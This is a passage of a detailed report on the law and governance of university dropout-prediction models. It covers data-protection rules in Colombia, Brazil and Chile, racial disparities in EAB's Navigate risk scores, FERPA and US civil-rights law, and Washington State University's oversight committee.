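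Whether CAPIRE's use stays retrospective also depends on what the university does with the findings. The university can shorten a chain of prerequisites without looking up any individual student. But Paz also recommends matching support to five types of student, including those who struggle early and those who become exhausted late in the degree. That would require classifying current students, a new use of their data that would need its own approval.

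A Mexican project gives more detail about approval but is closer to live use. *The Facts Behind the Prophecy* (Talamás-Carvajal, Ceballos and Hilliger, 2025) analysed about 124,000 students at Tecnológico de Monterrey. The university's data owners and its data-security and information-management departments checked the privacy of collection, preparation and publication. This internal data review is not the same as approval by an ethics committee.

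Talamás-Carvajal and colleagues calculated how much each predictor raised or lowered a student's predicted risk compared with the average. They then asked mentors and tutors whether these explanations matched their experience, and reported a 90% match. This suggests that mentors would find the explanations believable, but not that the model has found why students leave. The team wants mentors to use the explanations when planning help for individual students, so this study of past records is a step towards intervention.

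### Colombia: consent, research and the regulator's guidance on AI

Law 1581 of 2012, Colombia's general data-protection law, normally requires an organisation to get a person's prior, express and informed authorisation to use their data. Public bodies are exempt when they need the information to carry out their legal functions, and this exemption probably covers the ministry's collection of student records. It is less likely to cover a private university that reuses those records to decide which students to call, so that university should check what its students agreed to.

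The research exception lets an organisation use data without the person's authorisation for historical, statistical or scientific purposes, but only if a law authorises that use, so calling a project statistical is not enough. For sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, the law separately permits historical, statistical and scientific uses if the organisation takes steps to remove people's identities.

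Some Colombians start university at 16 or 17, and the law gives minors extra protection. A parent or other legal representative normally authorises the use of a minor's data after hearing the minor's view, and any use must serve the minor's best interests and respect their fundamental rights. Using the data to offer tutoring could meet this test more easily than using it to withdraw funding.

In August 2024 the regulator, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), issued External Circular 002 on personal data in AI systems. Organisations must consider whether using the data is suitable, necessary and proportionate. If a system is likely to create a high risk for people, they must carry out a privacy impact study before designing it. If they cannot tell whether using the data will cause serious harm, they should refrain from using it or take precautions.

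Under the necessity test, as under the European one, a university would have to ask whether a simpler rule would work as well as a dropout model. It would have to ask this before training the model, because the study comes before the design.

Students can ask to see and correct their data and can complain to the SIC, but neither Law 1581 nor the circular gives them a specific right to have a person review an automated decision. A student at a public university who loses a grant can also rely on the constitutional right to due process in administrative matters. The SIC cannot fine public bodies under Law 1581 and must refer suspected breaches to the Procuraduría, which disciplines public officials.

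### Brazil: academic purposes and the dispute over human review

Brazil's general data law, the LGPD, largely exempts processing "exclusively" for academic purposes, but researchers still need one of the law's grounds for using the data. One ground covers studies by a research body, which must anonymise the data whenever possible. The law defines a research body as a public body or a non-profit organisation whose mission includes research. Brazil's many for-profit universities do not qualify, so they would need another ground, such as consent or legitimate interests.

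The exemption covers only work done exclusively for academic purposes. A thesis on why students left between 2015 and 2020 can qualify. Once the university uses the thesis's model as an early-warning system to choose which students to call, the purpose is no longer exclusively academic and the whole law applies. The exemption also did not settle whether INEP could publish its census files, because publication serves many purposes besides research.

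Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, gives people the right to ask for a review of decisions based solely on automated processing that affect their interests, including decisions that define their personal or professional profile. This covers more than Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A student might be able to ask for a review of an automated dropout-risk flag that led only to a phone call.

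Lawyers disagree about whether a person must carry out the review. The law that Brazil's Congress passed in 2018 required review "by a natural person", but a provisional measure removed those words that December. In 2019 Congress added a clause requiring a human reviewer. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and Congress let the veto stand.

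This history is a strong argument against reading a general duty of human review into Article 20. Supporters of the duty reply that a review must be able to change the result, and that the law's principles of transparency and non-discrimination would achieve little if the software that produced the result also reviewed it.

Suppose a student has a risk score of 0.62 and loses a grant. If the system wrongly recorded a late fee payment, the university could correct the entry and rerun the model, and the score might fall below the threshold. That is a real review, even if no person weighs the case. But if the student stopped logging in because she was caring for a parent, rerunning the model will give 0.62 again, because the data don't include her reason. Only a person who hears her explanation can take it into account. A public university in Brazil should arrange such a hearing in any case,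 because the constitution guarantees a right of defence in administrative proceedings.

On request, the university must also explain the criteria and procedures behind the decision, but it may withhold trade secrets. If it withholds information for that reason, the data-protection authority, ANPD, can audit the system for discrimination.

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, could strengthen these rights. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. It does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026. If the Chamber amends it, the Senate will have to consider it again.

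The Senate's version of Brazil's AI bill treats AI as high-risk when it is a determining factor in selecting students for admission. It does the same when an institution uses AI for assessments that determine academic progress, or to monitor students, unless the monitoring is purely for security. The EU's high-risk list covers student monitoring only when it is used to detect prohibited behaviour during tests. The Brazilian wording could include a dashboard that tracks logins to predict dropout, even if advisers use it only to offer help. For high-risk systems, the bill would give people a right to human review, taking account of the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

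### Chile: a new law modelled on the GDPR

Chile published Law 21.719 in December 2024. It rewrites the country's 1999 data law and creates a Personal Data Protection Agency. Its transitional provisions set its effective date as 1 December 2026, so universities should be following it now, unless a later law has changed that date.

Article 8 bis, the rule on automated decisions, closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers decisions with legal or significant effects and has similar exceptions. Even when an exception applies, the organisation must explain the decision, provide human intervention, let the person give their view, and review the decision on request.

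The Chilean article leaves out the GDPR's word "solely". It might therefore apply to a scholarship committee that reads each file but relies heavily on a dropout score, whereas in the EU the committee's involvement could take the decision outside Article 22. The new agency and the courts have not yet decided how much reliance on a score brings a decision under the Chilean article. Until then, a university that uses scores to help decide on funding would be wise to offer the safeguards even when a committee makes the final decision.

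Research is easier to justify. The law treats processing data solely for historical, statistical or scientific purposes, or for studies, as a legitimate interest if it serves the public interest. Researchers may then keep the data indefinitely, but they must ensure that nobody uses the data for any other purpose, and they must anonymise any data they publish.

| | Colombia | Brazil | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
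| Right to human review | No specific right | Right to review, but lawyers dispute whether a person must do it | Yes, for automated decisions with legal or significant effects |
| Research exemption | No authorisation needed if a law authorises the research use | Exclusively academic work is largely exempt, but still needs a lawful ground | Public-interest research counts as a legitimate interest |
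| Regulator | SIC, with public bodies' breaches referred to the Procuraduría | ANPD | Personal Data Protection Agency |

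## Vendor risk scores at American universities and the federal student-records law

Many American universities buy their risk scores from a company instead of building their own model. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets them send student records to the company without the students' consent. No federal law gives those students a right like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR.

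The best-documented case is Navigate, advising software from the education company EAB. In 2021 Todd Feathers of The Markup, a non-profit news outlet, revealed that several universities' Navigate models used students' race to predict who would drop out.

### How often Navigate rated Black students high-risk

More than 500 universities used Navigate at the time. Feathers used state public-records laws to obtain documents about the models, and risk scores by race from four large public universities. His article, *Major Universities Are Using Race as a "High Impact Predictor" of Student Success*, compares how often the software rated Black and white students high-risk. Feathers gives these ratios for three of the four:

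| University | Black women compared with white women | Black men compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Amherst | 2.8 times as often | 3.9 times as often |
| Wisconsin–Milwaukee | 2.2 times as often | 2.9 times as often |
| Texas A&M | 2.4 times as often | 2.3 times as often |

The fourth was the University of Houston. At the universities that supplied data, the rate for Black students was two to four times the rate for white students, according to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021).

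A ratio does not show how many students received the high-risk label. That number depends heavily on the threshold. Navigate gives each student a success score, the estimated chance of continuing, so a low score means high risk. EAB's *Risk Threshold Configuration Report* (2020), written for one university, offers three standard settings for this threshold.

| Setting | Success score that counts as high-risk | Current students rated high-risk | Past students in that band who continued |
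|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Below 0.33 | 4.1% | 35.0% |
| Population Health | Below 0.39 | 5.0% | 35.6% |
| Terciles | Below 0.88 | 33.3% | 74.1% |

Under the last setting, a student with an estimated 87% chance of continuing appears in red as high-risk. An adviser who does not know which setting the university chose could badly misread the colour.

### How race entered the models

EAB built a separate model for each university. For Wisconsin–Milwaukee, it used the records of students who entered between 2006 and 2018 to fit several logistic regressions for students at different stages. EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020) for that university lists race as a "high impact predictor" for students who had not yet enrolled and for students on their first day. EAB uses this term for a variable that accounts for more than 5% of the variation in scores within a group. Once students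 had earned credits, race became a minor predictor, and grades and course load mattered more. Like the Irvine model, which relied on background at enrolment, the model relied most on race when the university had little information about the student.

The model for South Dakota State University also used race at every stage, but EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020) for that university lists race as a minor predictor each time.

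EAB compared its model with ranking students by grade average. If Wisconsin–Milwaukee contacted a quarter of its students, the model would find 47% of those about to leave, the grade ranking would find 35%, and choosing at random would find 25%. EAB also tested the model's accuracy for transfer students and for students with different grades and credits, but the performance results do not include a test by race.

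### What advisers saw

An adviser who opened a student's profile saw the student's risk of dropping out within their chosen major, rated high, moderate or low. A function called Major Explorer showed how that risk might fall if the student switched majors. In The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton professor of African American studies, warned of "even more educational steering", because advisers already tell Black, Latino and Indigenous students not to aim for certain majors. Faculty members told Feathers that the software encouraged them to move high-risk students into "easier" majors, and especially out of mathematics and science.

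The Wisconsin–Milwaukee model suggests how a change of major could improve a student's score. One of its high-impact predictors for students on their first day was the average success of everyone in their major. If 70% of physics students continue and 90% of sociology students do, a physics student who switches to sociology will probably get a better score even if nothing else about her changes. The better score is a poor reason to switch, since sociology students may do well because they like sociology, and she might not. EAB warns in its own report that a variable can be a predictor in the model without having a causal effect, and advises against acting on individual variables without separate evidence about causes. Yet Major Explorer invited advisers to do something very close to what EAB advised against.

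The Markup's data include risk scores but don't show how many students changed major because of their score. The design could plausibly steer students into other majors, but nobody has measured whether it does.

Advisers also had little chance of noticing that race affected a score. EAB's *Understanding the Risk Score* (2018) lists eight factors that a profile could display, such as grade average and transfer status. Race is not among them, and EAB acknowledges that the profile does not show every factor in the model. Zona-M's *Schools keep using algorithms they don't understand* (2021) quotes an adviser interviewed by The Markup who learned "over and over" that the algorithm was "proprietary and protected".

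### How EAB and the universities replied

Ed Venit, an EAB executive, told Feathers that universities decide which variables to use, and that EAB offers race as an option to highlight disparities and push universities to act on them. Representatives of Texas A&M, Massachusetts Amherst and Wisconsin–Milwaukee said they did not know exactly how the software weighed race. Some administrators at Texas A&M had not known that it used race at all, which casts doubt on whether the university meaningfully chose to include it.

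The correspondence over Feathers's requests shows that some universities could do little to check their risk scores. Officials at Massachusetts Amherst said they did not hold EAB's reports on the university's own model, and EAB asked them to withhold the reports as trade secrets (Feathers, 2020, *UMass EAB data request*). Houston released its records only after a ruling by the Texas attorney general (Feathers, 2020, *EAB risk score reports (University Of Houston)*). South Dakota State also cited trade secrets at first, then handed over the model reports. But it said it had no record of risk scores by race and could not produce one with a standard database query (Feathers, 2020, *EAB risk score reports (South Dakota State University)*), so it could hardly have been monitoring racial disparities in the scores.

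EAB's published advice in *8 Essential Predictive Models for Higher Ed* is better than this. It tells colleges to make sure a vendor lets them examine and discuss a model's variables and methods.

After the article appeared, Texas A&M announced it would remove the scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for new models without race. Massachusetts Amherst seemed to have hidden the scores from some users but would not confirm it. Houston changed nothing. Wisconsin–Milwaukee, South Dakota State, Texas Tech and Kansas State did not answer The Markup's questions. EAB said it was reviewing the use of demographic data with its client universities, so the 2020 documents are weak evidence about the models universities use now.

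### Georgia State's alerts

Georgia State University built its advising system, GPS Advising, with EAB and launched it in 2012. The system checks more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against roughly 800 risk factors, according to university figures cited in *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026). It alerts an adviser when a student goes off course.

Many of the triggers are specific events, such as a missed quiz, less frequent logins or a late tuition payment, after which the adviser calls, emails or texts the student. Such an alert is more useful than a risk score of 0.62 because it gives the adviser something specific to discuss. Georgia State also hired more advisers, so that a student would hear from a person within about 48 hours. A chatbot called Pounce answers questions about enrolment.

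The university reports that more than 250,000 meetings followed alerts, that graduation rates rose, and that racial gaps narrowed sharply. Graduation rates can rise for many reasons over a decade, so the randomised trial described earlier is better evidence, although it did not test the alerts alone.

Georgia State also gives small grants to students who would otherwise be dropped from their courses over unpaid bills. State policy requires universities to drop students with outstanding balances in the first week of term, and Georgia State was dropping more than 1,000 otherwise successful students each semester, often over a few hundred dollars. Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction* reports that the university has awarded more than 11,000 of these grants since 2011 and that about 86% of recipients graduate. Since the university chooses students who are already close to finishing,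 many might have found the money and graduated anyway. It can also identify them from their transcripts and unpaid bills, without a dropout model.

### When unequal flags are a sign of error

The gaps Feathers found do not by themselves prove that Navigate was less accurate for Black students. Suppose a university has two groups of 1,000 students, and 10% of the first group and 30% of the second leave. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the students who leave, and half of the students it flags do leave. It would then flag 12% of the first group and 36% of the second, even though it is equally accurate for both on these two measures.

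| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers | 100 | 300 |
| Leavers flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Stayers flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Share of the group flagged | 12% | 36% |
| Share of stayers flagged | 6.7% | 25.7% |

The model has the same precision and recall for both groups, but it flags students in the second group three times as often. A student in the second group who would have stayed is nearly four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the first. When groups leave at different rates, no imperfect model can equalise precision, recall and the rate of wrong flags at once. A university has to decide which kind of equality matters for the intervention it plans.

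In other models, the errors differ by race. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara and colleagues (2024) used federal survey data on 15,244 students to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree.

| Group | Graduates the models expected to fail | Non-graduates the models expected to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |

The models' errors can harm different groups depending on how a university uses the predictions. If it used them to award scholarships, the first column would matter most, because Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated would be more likely to be denied one. If it used them to offer tutoring, the second column would matter too, because the models would miss 65% of the white students who needed help but only 33% of the Black students.

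*Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines a vendor-run system at a public college, where domestic students had among the highest flag rates and international students had the highest predicted success. An international student in difficulty might therefore never appear on the list an adviser works through. If advisers can see only 40 students, a correction that adds one student to the list must also remove another.

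Gándara and colleagues found that common statistical methods for reducing bias were generally ineffective at removing the gaps. Their co-author Hadis Anahideh told Education Week (2024) that adding more examples of successful students from different backgrounds did not remove the bias either. According to AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, no method eliminated the disparities under every definition of fairness. This is partly expected, given the arithmetic above. The study used a national survey, so it cannot show that Navigate or any other commercial product makes errors of the same size.

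### Why deleting race does not remove its influence

Texas A&M asked for a model that leaves out race, but other facts about a student can stand in for it. Brookings gives income, school district and neighbourhood as examples. Iris Palmer of the think tank New America told The Markup that an algorithm can predict race from a combination of postcode, school name and family income.

Suppose a university has had 1,000 Black students, 30% of whom dropped out, and 1,000 white students, 15% of whom dropped out. The students come from two neighbourhoods, North and South. North has 800 of the Black students and 200 of the white students, and South has the other 200 Black students and 800 white students. Within each racial group, the dropout rate is the same in both neighbourhoods.

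A model that uses only the neighbourhood calculates a risk of 0.27 for North (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.15) and 0.18 for South. If the university flags scores above 0.25, it flags everyone from North. It therefore flags 80% of Black students and 20% of white students, a fourfold difference, even though the model uses no racial data.

It also makes new mistakes. The 200 Black students from South get a low score and no call, although 30% of students like them left. The 200 white students from North get a call, although they are less likely to need one. A model that used race would give every Black student 0.30 and every white student 0.15. With the same 1,000 flags, it would find 300 leavers instead of 270, but it would flag every Black student and no white students. That might be tolerable if a flag brought an offer of tutoring, but it would be appalling if advisers used the flag to discourage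 students from studying physics.

Some researchers think race should stay in the model because the same fact can mean different things for students of different races. Admission-test scores, for instance, can predict graduation less accurately for Black and Hispanic students. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) used a national education survey to simulate college admissions based on predicted grades. Its race-blind model ranked some Black applicants in the wrong order relative to one another, an error that including race could correct.

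Including protected attributes seems to improve dropout models only slightly. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) used the records of residential and online students at a large American research university to predict who would leave after a year. They trained models with and without four attributes: gender, underrepresented minority status, first-generation college status and high financial need. Including them made no difference to overall accuracy and improved fairness only marginally. The researchers lean towards including the attributes but recommend that each university test this on its own students.

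Critics reply that a small statistical benefit is not worth the risk of misuse. *Universities Use Software That Assigns Race as a High Impact Predictor*, in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, quotes Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, who warned that a university can start with the best intentions and be "doing further harm" within very few steps. EAB's Navigate software is evidence for her warning, because EAB sold its score as a way to direct help but also included a tool for changing majors.

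A university can leave race out of the model but keep it in a separate file for testing. It needs that file to count the students wrongly flagged and the dropouts missed in each group, and to check whether postcode is acting as a proxy for race. This arrangement is usually better if leaving race out reduces accuracy as little as Yu and colleagues found.

### How FERPA lets vendors receive student records

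FERPA dates from 1974 and covers nearly all American universities. An education record is any record that relates directly to a student and is maintained by the institution or someone acting for it. Exceptions include private notes that an adviser makes as a memory aid and shares with nobody except a temporary substitute. At university, the rights over education records belong to the student, even at 17.

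Universities normally need a student's written consent to disclose identifiable records. Vendors usually avoid this requirement through the "school official" exception. A company counts as a school official if it:

- performs a service for which the university would otherwise use its own staff;
- is under the university's direct control in how it uses and maintains the records;
- uses the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and does not pass them on without authority.

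In its annual notice to students, the university must also explain who counts as a school official and what counts as a legitimate educational interest in the records. It does not have to name the company or mention risk scores.

FERPA's direct-control requirement applies to student records but not to the vendor's model. A university can satisfy it with a contract that forbids EAB to sell student data, even if the university doesn't know how the software weighs race. The University of Massachusetts Amherst could comply with this part of the law without having a report on its own model.

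A second exception covers studies that an organisation carries out for a university to develop, validate or administer predictive tests, to administer student aid, or to improve instruction. The university and the organisation need a written agreement that states the study's purpose, scope and duration. Nobody outside the organisation may be able to identify students from the study, and the organisation must destroy the data when it no longer needs them. Research on why past students left could fit this exception if it aims to improve teaching. If the project then starts producing a weekly list of students to call, the exception does not cover the list, because its purpose is to identify students to advisers. The project would need a different legal basis for that use, usually the school-official exception.

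(If the university first removes all identifying information to the standard described earlier, it needs neither exception.)

FERPA does not regulate the decisions a university makes using a risk score. As of December 2026, it gives students no right to refuse profiling, to have a person review an automated decision, or to be told that a score affected a decision. A university could automatically withdraw a discretionary grant without breaching FERPA if the records it used were accurate and it had shared them lawfully with the vendor.

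### Whether a risk score is an education record

FERPA does not mention risk scores, but most of them fit its definition of an education record. A score in Navigate is attached to a named student, and EAB stores it on the university's behalf. The best argument against treating it as an education record is that the university may not "maintain" it. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that grades pupils give each other's work are not education records at that stage, and suggested that "maintain" means keeping records in a permanent file or database. A score that software calculates on request and then deletes might therefore fall outside FERPA, but the law almost certainly covers a score that the university saves each week so that advisers can follow a student's progress.

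If the score is an education record, the university must let the student see it within 45 days of a request and must respond to reasonable requests to explain it. The right to inspect has exceptions, such as parents' financial records, but none for trade secrets, so a vendor's contract should not prevent a student from seeing her own score. The right does not cover the model's weights, because they do not relate directly to any one student. FERPA probably requires the university to explain what the score means, but that is much less than the Court of Justice of the EU required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

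Students can also ask the university to correct a record that is inaccurate, misleading or in breach of their privacy. If the university refuses, they can have a hearing and, if they lose, add a statement to the file. A student whose score is high because the system wrongly recorded a late payment can use this right to correct the payment record, but she would find it harder to challenge the prediction itself. The US Department of Education has long interpreted the right as a way to correct facts, not to contest grades or other judgements, and a university would say that an estimate calculated correctly from accurate data is a judgement.

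Enforcement is weak too. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students cannot sue under FERPA. They can complain to the Department of Education, which can in principle withhold federal funds.

### Civil-rights law

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Its rules for a model that uses race directly differ from its rules for one that only affects racial groups unequally.

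In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court found race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina unlawful. The case did not concern advising, but a university that gave students tutoring partly because a model counted their race would be treating students differently by race, and would now have to defend that choice under a very demanding test. Using race only to check a model for errors is much easier to defend, because it does not change how the university treats any individual student.

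Students harmed by a race-blind model have less protection. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, so a student would need more than evidence that a model flags Black students four times as often. Federal agencies used to pursue cases about unequal effects, but an executive order of April 2025 made such cases a low priority. In December 2025 the Department of Justice removed the rule against unequal effects from its Title VI regulations.

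A similar problem arose in Wisconsin's schools, where students told The Markup that they found the state's dropout labels stigmatising. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said there could be a civil-rights violation if demonstrable benefits, such as higher graduation rates, do not offset the stigma (The Markup, 2023). If he is right, a university's evidence that its intervention works could also matter in a legal dispute. But given *Sandoval*, a student would still struggle to bring such a claim without evidence of intent.

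### State AI laws that cover education

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It would have required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that are a substantial factor in important decisions, including those about "education enrollment or an education opportunity". Lawmakers postponed it until June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law drops the general duty of care and mainly requires organisations to tell people about automated decision-making, explain adverse results and offer human review.

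The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so these duties do not apply as of December 2026. Lawmakers have moved the date before, so a university in Colorado should confirm it. Like the original law, it focuses on consequential decisions. A score that leads only to a phone call would probably fall outside it, but one that helps decide who keeps a place might be covered.

California's privacy regulations also impose extra duties on businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, including decisions about education enrolment and opportunities. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, but only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The privacy law behind the regulations covers for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it does not apply to public and non-profit universities. A large for-profit college could be subject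 to the rules if it used software to expel students.

Texas, home to three of the universities in The Markup's story, has had an AI law in force since 1 January 2026. It bans developing or using AI systems with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, unequal effects alone do not prove that intent. The law also requires state agencies, but not public universities, to disclose their use of AI.

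### The protections that Student Defense wants

The legal advocacy group Student Defense published *Students at Stake* in September 2026. It concludes that safeguards for students have fallen behind universities' use of AI, according to *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI* (Sanchez, 2026). The group considers AI especially risky in advising, counselling and student services, because incorrect guidance can have academic or financial consequences. It recommends that, before adopting a product, a university ask what problem it is trying to solve, whether its policies can manage the risks, whether it is being open with students and whether the product benefits them.

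Those questions would have helped the universities in The Markup's investigation, some of which could not explain how their models used race. But the questions are advice, as is the "Student AI Bill of Rights" that Student Defense published in April 2026 as a guide for colleges. A student can rely on such commitments only if her university adopts them and sets up a way to enforce them.

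## Institutional review of a dropout model: Washington State University's oversight committee

Student Defense's questions are useful only if someone has to answer them before a university starts using a model. American law seldom requires that, so it depends on the university's own procedures. In *Ethical Oversight of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, Kane and Davis (2026) describe how Washington State University set up a committee to oversee a dropout model it had built itself. They are unusually candid, and report that no voting member agreed that the project was transparent. But advisers already had the model before the committee existed, and Kane and Davis chaired the committee themselves.

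### The model and the advisers' dashboard

Washington State has six campuses. The main one is residential and takes mostly school-leavers, one is entirely online, and two admit only transfer students. The Office of Institutional Research, which analyses the university's data, built the model and released it in the 2021–22 academic year. The office worked under the Provost's Office, which runs academic affairs. The model was meant to help advisers identify, as early as possible in the first semester, new students who might not return for a second year.

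An earlier tool had put students from every year into one model. Students close to graduation usually finish, so new students looked likely to leave by comparison, and the tool flagged so many of them that advisers could not use the list. The new system therefore compares new students only with earlier new students. The team also fitted separate models for each campus, and for first-time and transfer students, because a single model would have been accurate mainly for the largest campus. However, splitting the data leaves the model for a small campus with fewer examples of students who left.

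Each model trains on five years of past entrants, dropping the oldest year when a new one is added. It uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects some of the errors of those before it. On the first day of term, the predictors include school grades, demographic data and unmet financial need. The team added census figures on poverty, income, education and population for the postcode of the student's last school. As the semester goes on, the models also use course registrations, dropped courses and midterm grades.

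Every night, the system takes in new data and updates a dashboard for advisers. The dashboard shows each student's score on a dial, their current courses and grades, and the factors behind the score. The university calls the system a "student support model" to avoid describing students as risks, but a high score still means that the student may leave.

### A committee formed after the launch

The committee first met in October 2022 and then met every three to four weeks. Its 13 original members came from advising, admissions, information technology, student affairs, institutional research, the Provost's Office, and the university's campuses and colleges. Kane and Davis do not mention any student members.

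The Provost's Office gave the committee authority to review the model, guide its development and oversee its use across the university. The quoted charge does not mention the power to stop the model. A committee without that power can still improve a system, but it has little leverage if the office that owns the system disagrees with it.

Much of the early discussion was about which data to use. The committee considered logins to the course website and card swipes at the recreation centre and the mathematics tutoring centre. It refused to use card swipes at residence halls because of privacy, which is sensible, since those swipes record when students come home at night.

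Otherwise, the members mostly wanted more data, because the model predicted poorly until midterm grades arrived, and many students were already in serious trouble by then. An oversight committee can therefore expand monitoring of students as well as restrain it. Card swipes at the recreation centre are a doubtful addition, because a student who works evenings or has a disability may never go there. Students are also unlikely to learn about such uses of their data from a general privacy policy. Kane and Davis cite a review of policies at 151 American universities, which found that most dealt with traditional records such as grades and were poorly suited to data like card swipes.

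The committee's independence was limited. Kane was assistant director of the office that built the model, and Davis was a vice provost in the office that had directed the work. They set the agenda for each meeting, and Kane took the notes when the committee discussed its vote. Insiders know the data and can get changes made, which an outside panel might find difficult, but they also have a stake in the project's success.

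Washington State University is stricter about research. *Research Involving Human Subjects* requires the university's research ethics board to include at least one person with no other connection to the university. Members with a conflict of interest may answer the board's questions but not take part in the review. The board can refuse or suspend a project, and the university cannot overrule a refusal.

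### What the committee's vote found

The co-chairs thought the committee had focused too much on data and too little on how staff used the model. They asked members to score the whole project in an online poll, using a rubric adapted from the British government's Data Ethics Framework. Seven of the ten members who attended voted, while the two co-chairs and the model's developer abstained.

With seven voters, each vote equals about 14 percentage points, so counts are clearer than percentages. The table combines "agree" with "strongly agree", and "disagree" with "strongly disagree".

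| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the project is publicly available (transparency) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| The project has mechanisms for scrutiny (accountability) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Outcomes are just, with negligible harm (fairness) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The benefit is clearly defined and understood | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The team is diverse and has enough expert input | 5 | 2 | 0 |
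| Legal requirements are clear | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| The data are good, representative and reliable | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| The model is reproducible and likely to be valid | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Long-term evaluation and maintenance are in place | 1 | 4 | 2 |

(The percentages for the legal question fit six voters, so one person apparently skipped it.)

For this poll, "public" meant the university's students and employees. The transparency result therefore means that no voter thought students and staff could readily find out about the model, which was scoring students every night. Only 14% agreed that the project had proper mechanisms for scrutiny, even though the voters were members of the oversight committee, the main mechanism it had.

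The fairness result, 43% in agreement, is the best of the three main scores but also the hardest to interpret. It records the opinions of three people, and Kane and Davis don't report error rates by group, which would help show how the model treated different students. The high score for diverse expertise also deserves some scepticism, because the voters were partly rating themselves and the committee had no student member.

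The exercise was still useful because the co-chairs learned that members were less concerned about accuracy and data than expected, and more worried about secrecy and misinterpretation. Any university could repeat the poll in an hour. A secret ballot that included students and some advisers from outside the committee would give more reliable results.

### From predicting departure to predicting a failed course

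The committee recommended better training for advisers, more involvement by lecturers, regular feedback from advisers and an internal website explaining the model. The university's new privacy officer later joined the committee. Kane and Davis describe the website as planned work, motivated partly by a state bill on AI transparency that had not passed but might eventually require something similar.

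The university's largest change was to make the model predict whether a new student will fail a course in the first term, instead of whether the student will return for a second year. Advisers had complained that they could not tell why the model had flagged a student, or could do nothing about the reasons, such as the characteristics of the student's high school. The university was testing the new version by the time of the 2026 paper.

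A failed course is easier to act on because an adviser can suggest tutoring and the result arrives soon, as with the Open University's assignment predictions. The new model also compares the difficulty of a student's courses with the student's earlier record. If someone with low school grades has registered for several hard courses, an adviser can discuss the load before the student falls behind. The university will need a rule against using this comparison to push students out of demanding majors, which critics feared would happen with Navigate.

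The change also narrows what the university can detect. Its early analyses had linked leaving to unmet financial need of more than $7,000. A student who is passing everything but cannot pay next term's fees may now get no flag. Kane and Davis acknowledge that students leave for many nonacademic reasons. A university that makes this switch should keep another way to find students with money trouble, such as a list of unpaid bills.

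The university also hopes to record when staff contact a student and add those records to the model. If advisers contact mainly the students who are doing worst, the model may associate contact with failure and raise the risk score of everyone an adviser has helped. The records are valuable for evaluating outreach, but it is safer to use them in a separate evaluation than as predictors.

### What a review before launch would have caught

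The team consulted advisers while designing the model, showed them the dashboard, and discussed how to read it. Even so, a formal review before the launch would probably have found most of the problems that later came up.

The lack of notice to students was the easiest problem to find. A reviewer would only have needed to ask to see what students had been told, and the university could have published a page informing them before the first score appeared.

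Testing the model week by week on past students would have shown how poorly it predicted dropout before midterm. This weakness undermined its main purpose, which was to give the university the earliest possible warning. Reviewers might have told advisers to ignore the score, or kept it off the dashboard, until midterm grades arrived.

Advisers could also have tried the dashboard on the records of students who had already left or graduated. If ten advisers had each looked at twenty profiles and written down what they would do, the university would have learned that knowing the characteristics of a student's high school does not help an adviser decide how to act. The exercise would also have raised the question of where to send students who need more help than an adviser can give. Kane and Davis write that the university still has no clear way to refer such students.

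Reviewers might also have questioned the census figures, since postcode data can serve as a proxy for race. The committee judged the model's administrative data to be low-risk, but Kane and Davis use "administrative data" to mean the university's own records, not the census data. They report no test of whether the census figures raised the scores of students from poor or minority neighbourhoods.

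A review on paper could not have shown whether the dashboard keeps students enrolled, and Kane and Davis report no results on that. But the reviewers could have required the university to find out. Because each campus had its own model, the university could have started on one campus and given the dashboard to a randomly chosen half of the advisers there.

### Why research ethics boards seldom review advising models

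Institutional review boards (IRBs) at American universities already examine the risks of research on human subjects before it starts, mainly under federal regulations known as the Common Rule. Kane and Davis do not mention any review of the dropout model by Washington State's IRB, and the regulations would probably not have required one.

The rule covers only research, which it defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", as reproduced in Evergreen State College's policy. *Working with the WSU Institutional Review Board (IRB)* explains that a survey of how well a teaching method works in one classroom is unlikely to qualify. Similarly, a model that helps advisers at one university decide whom to call is part of running that university.

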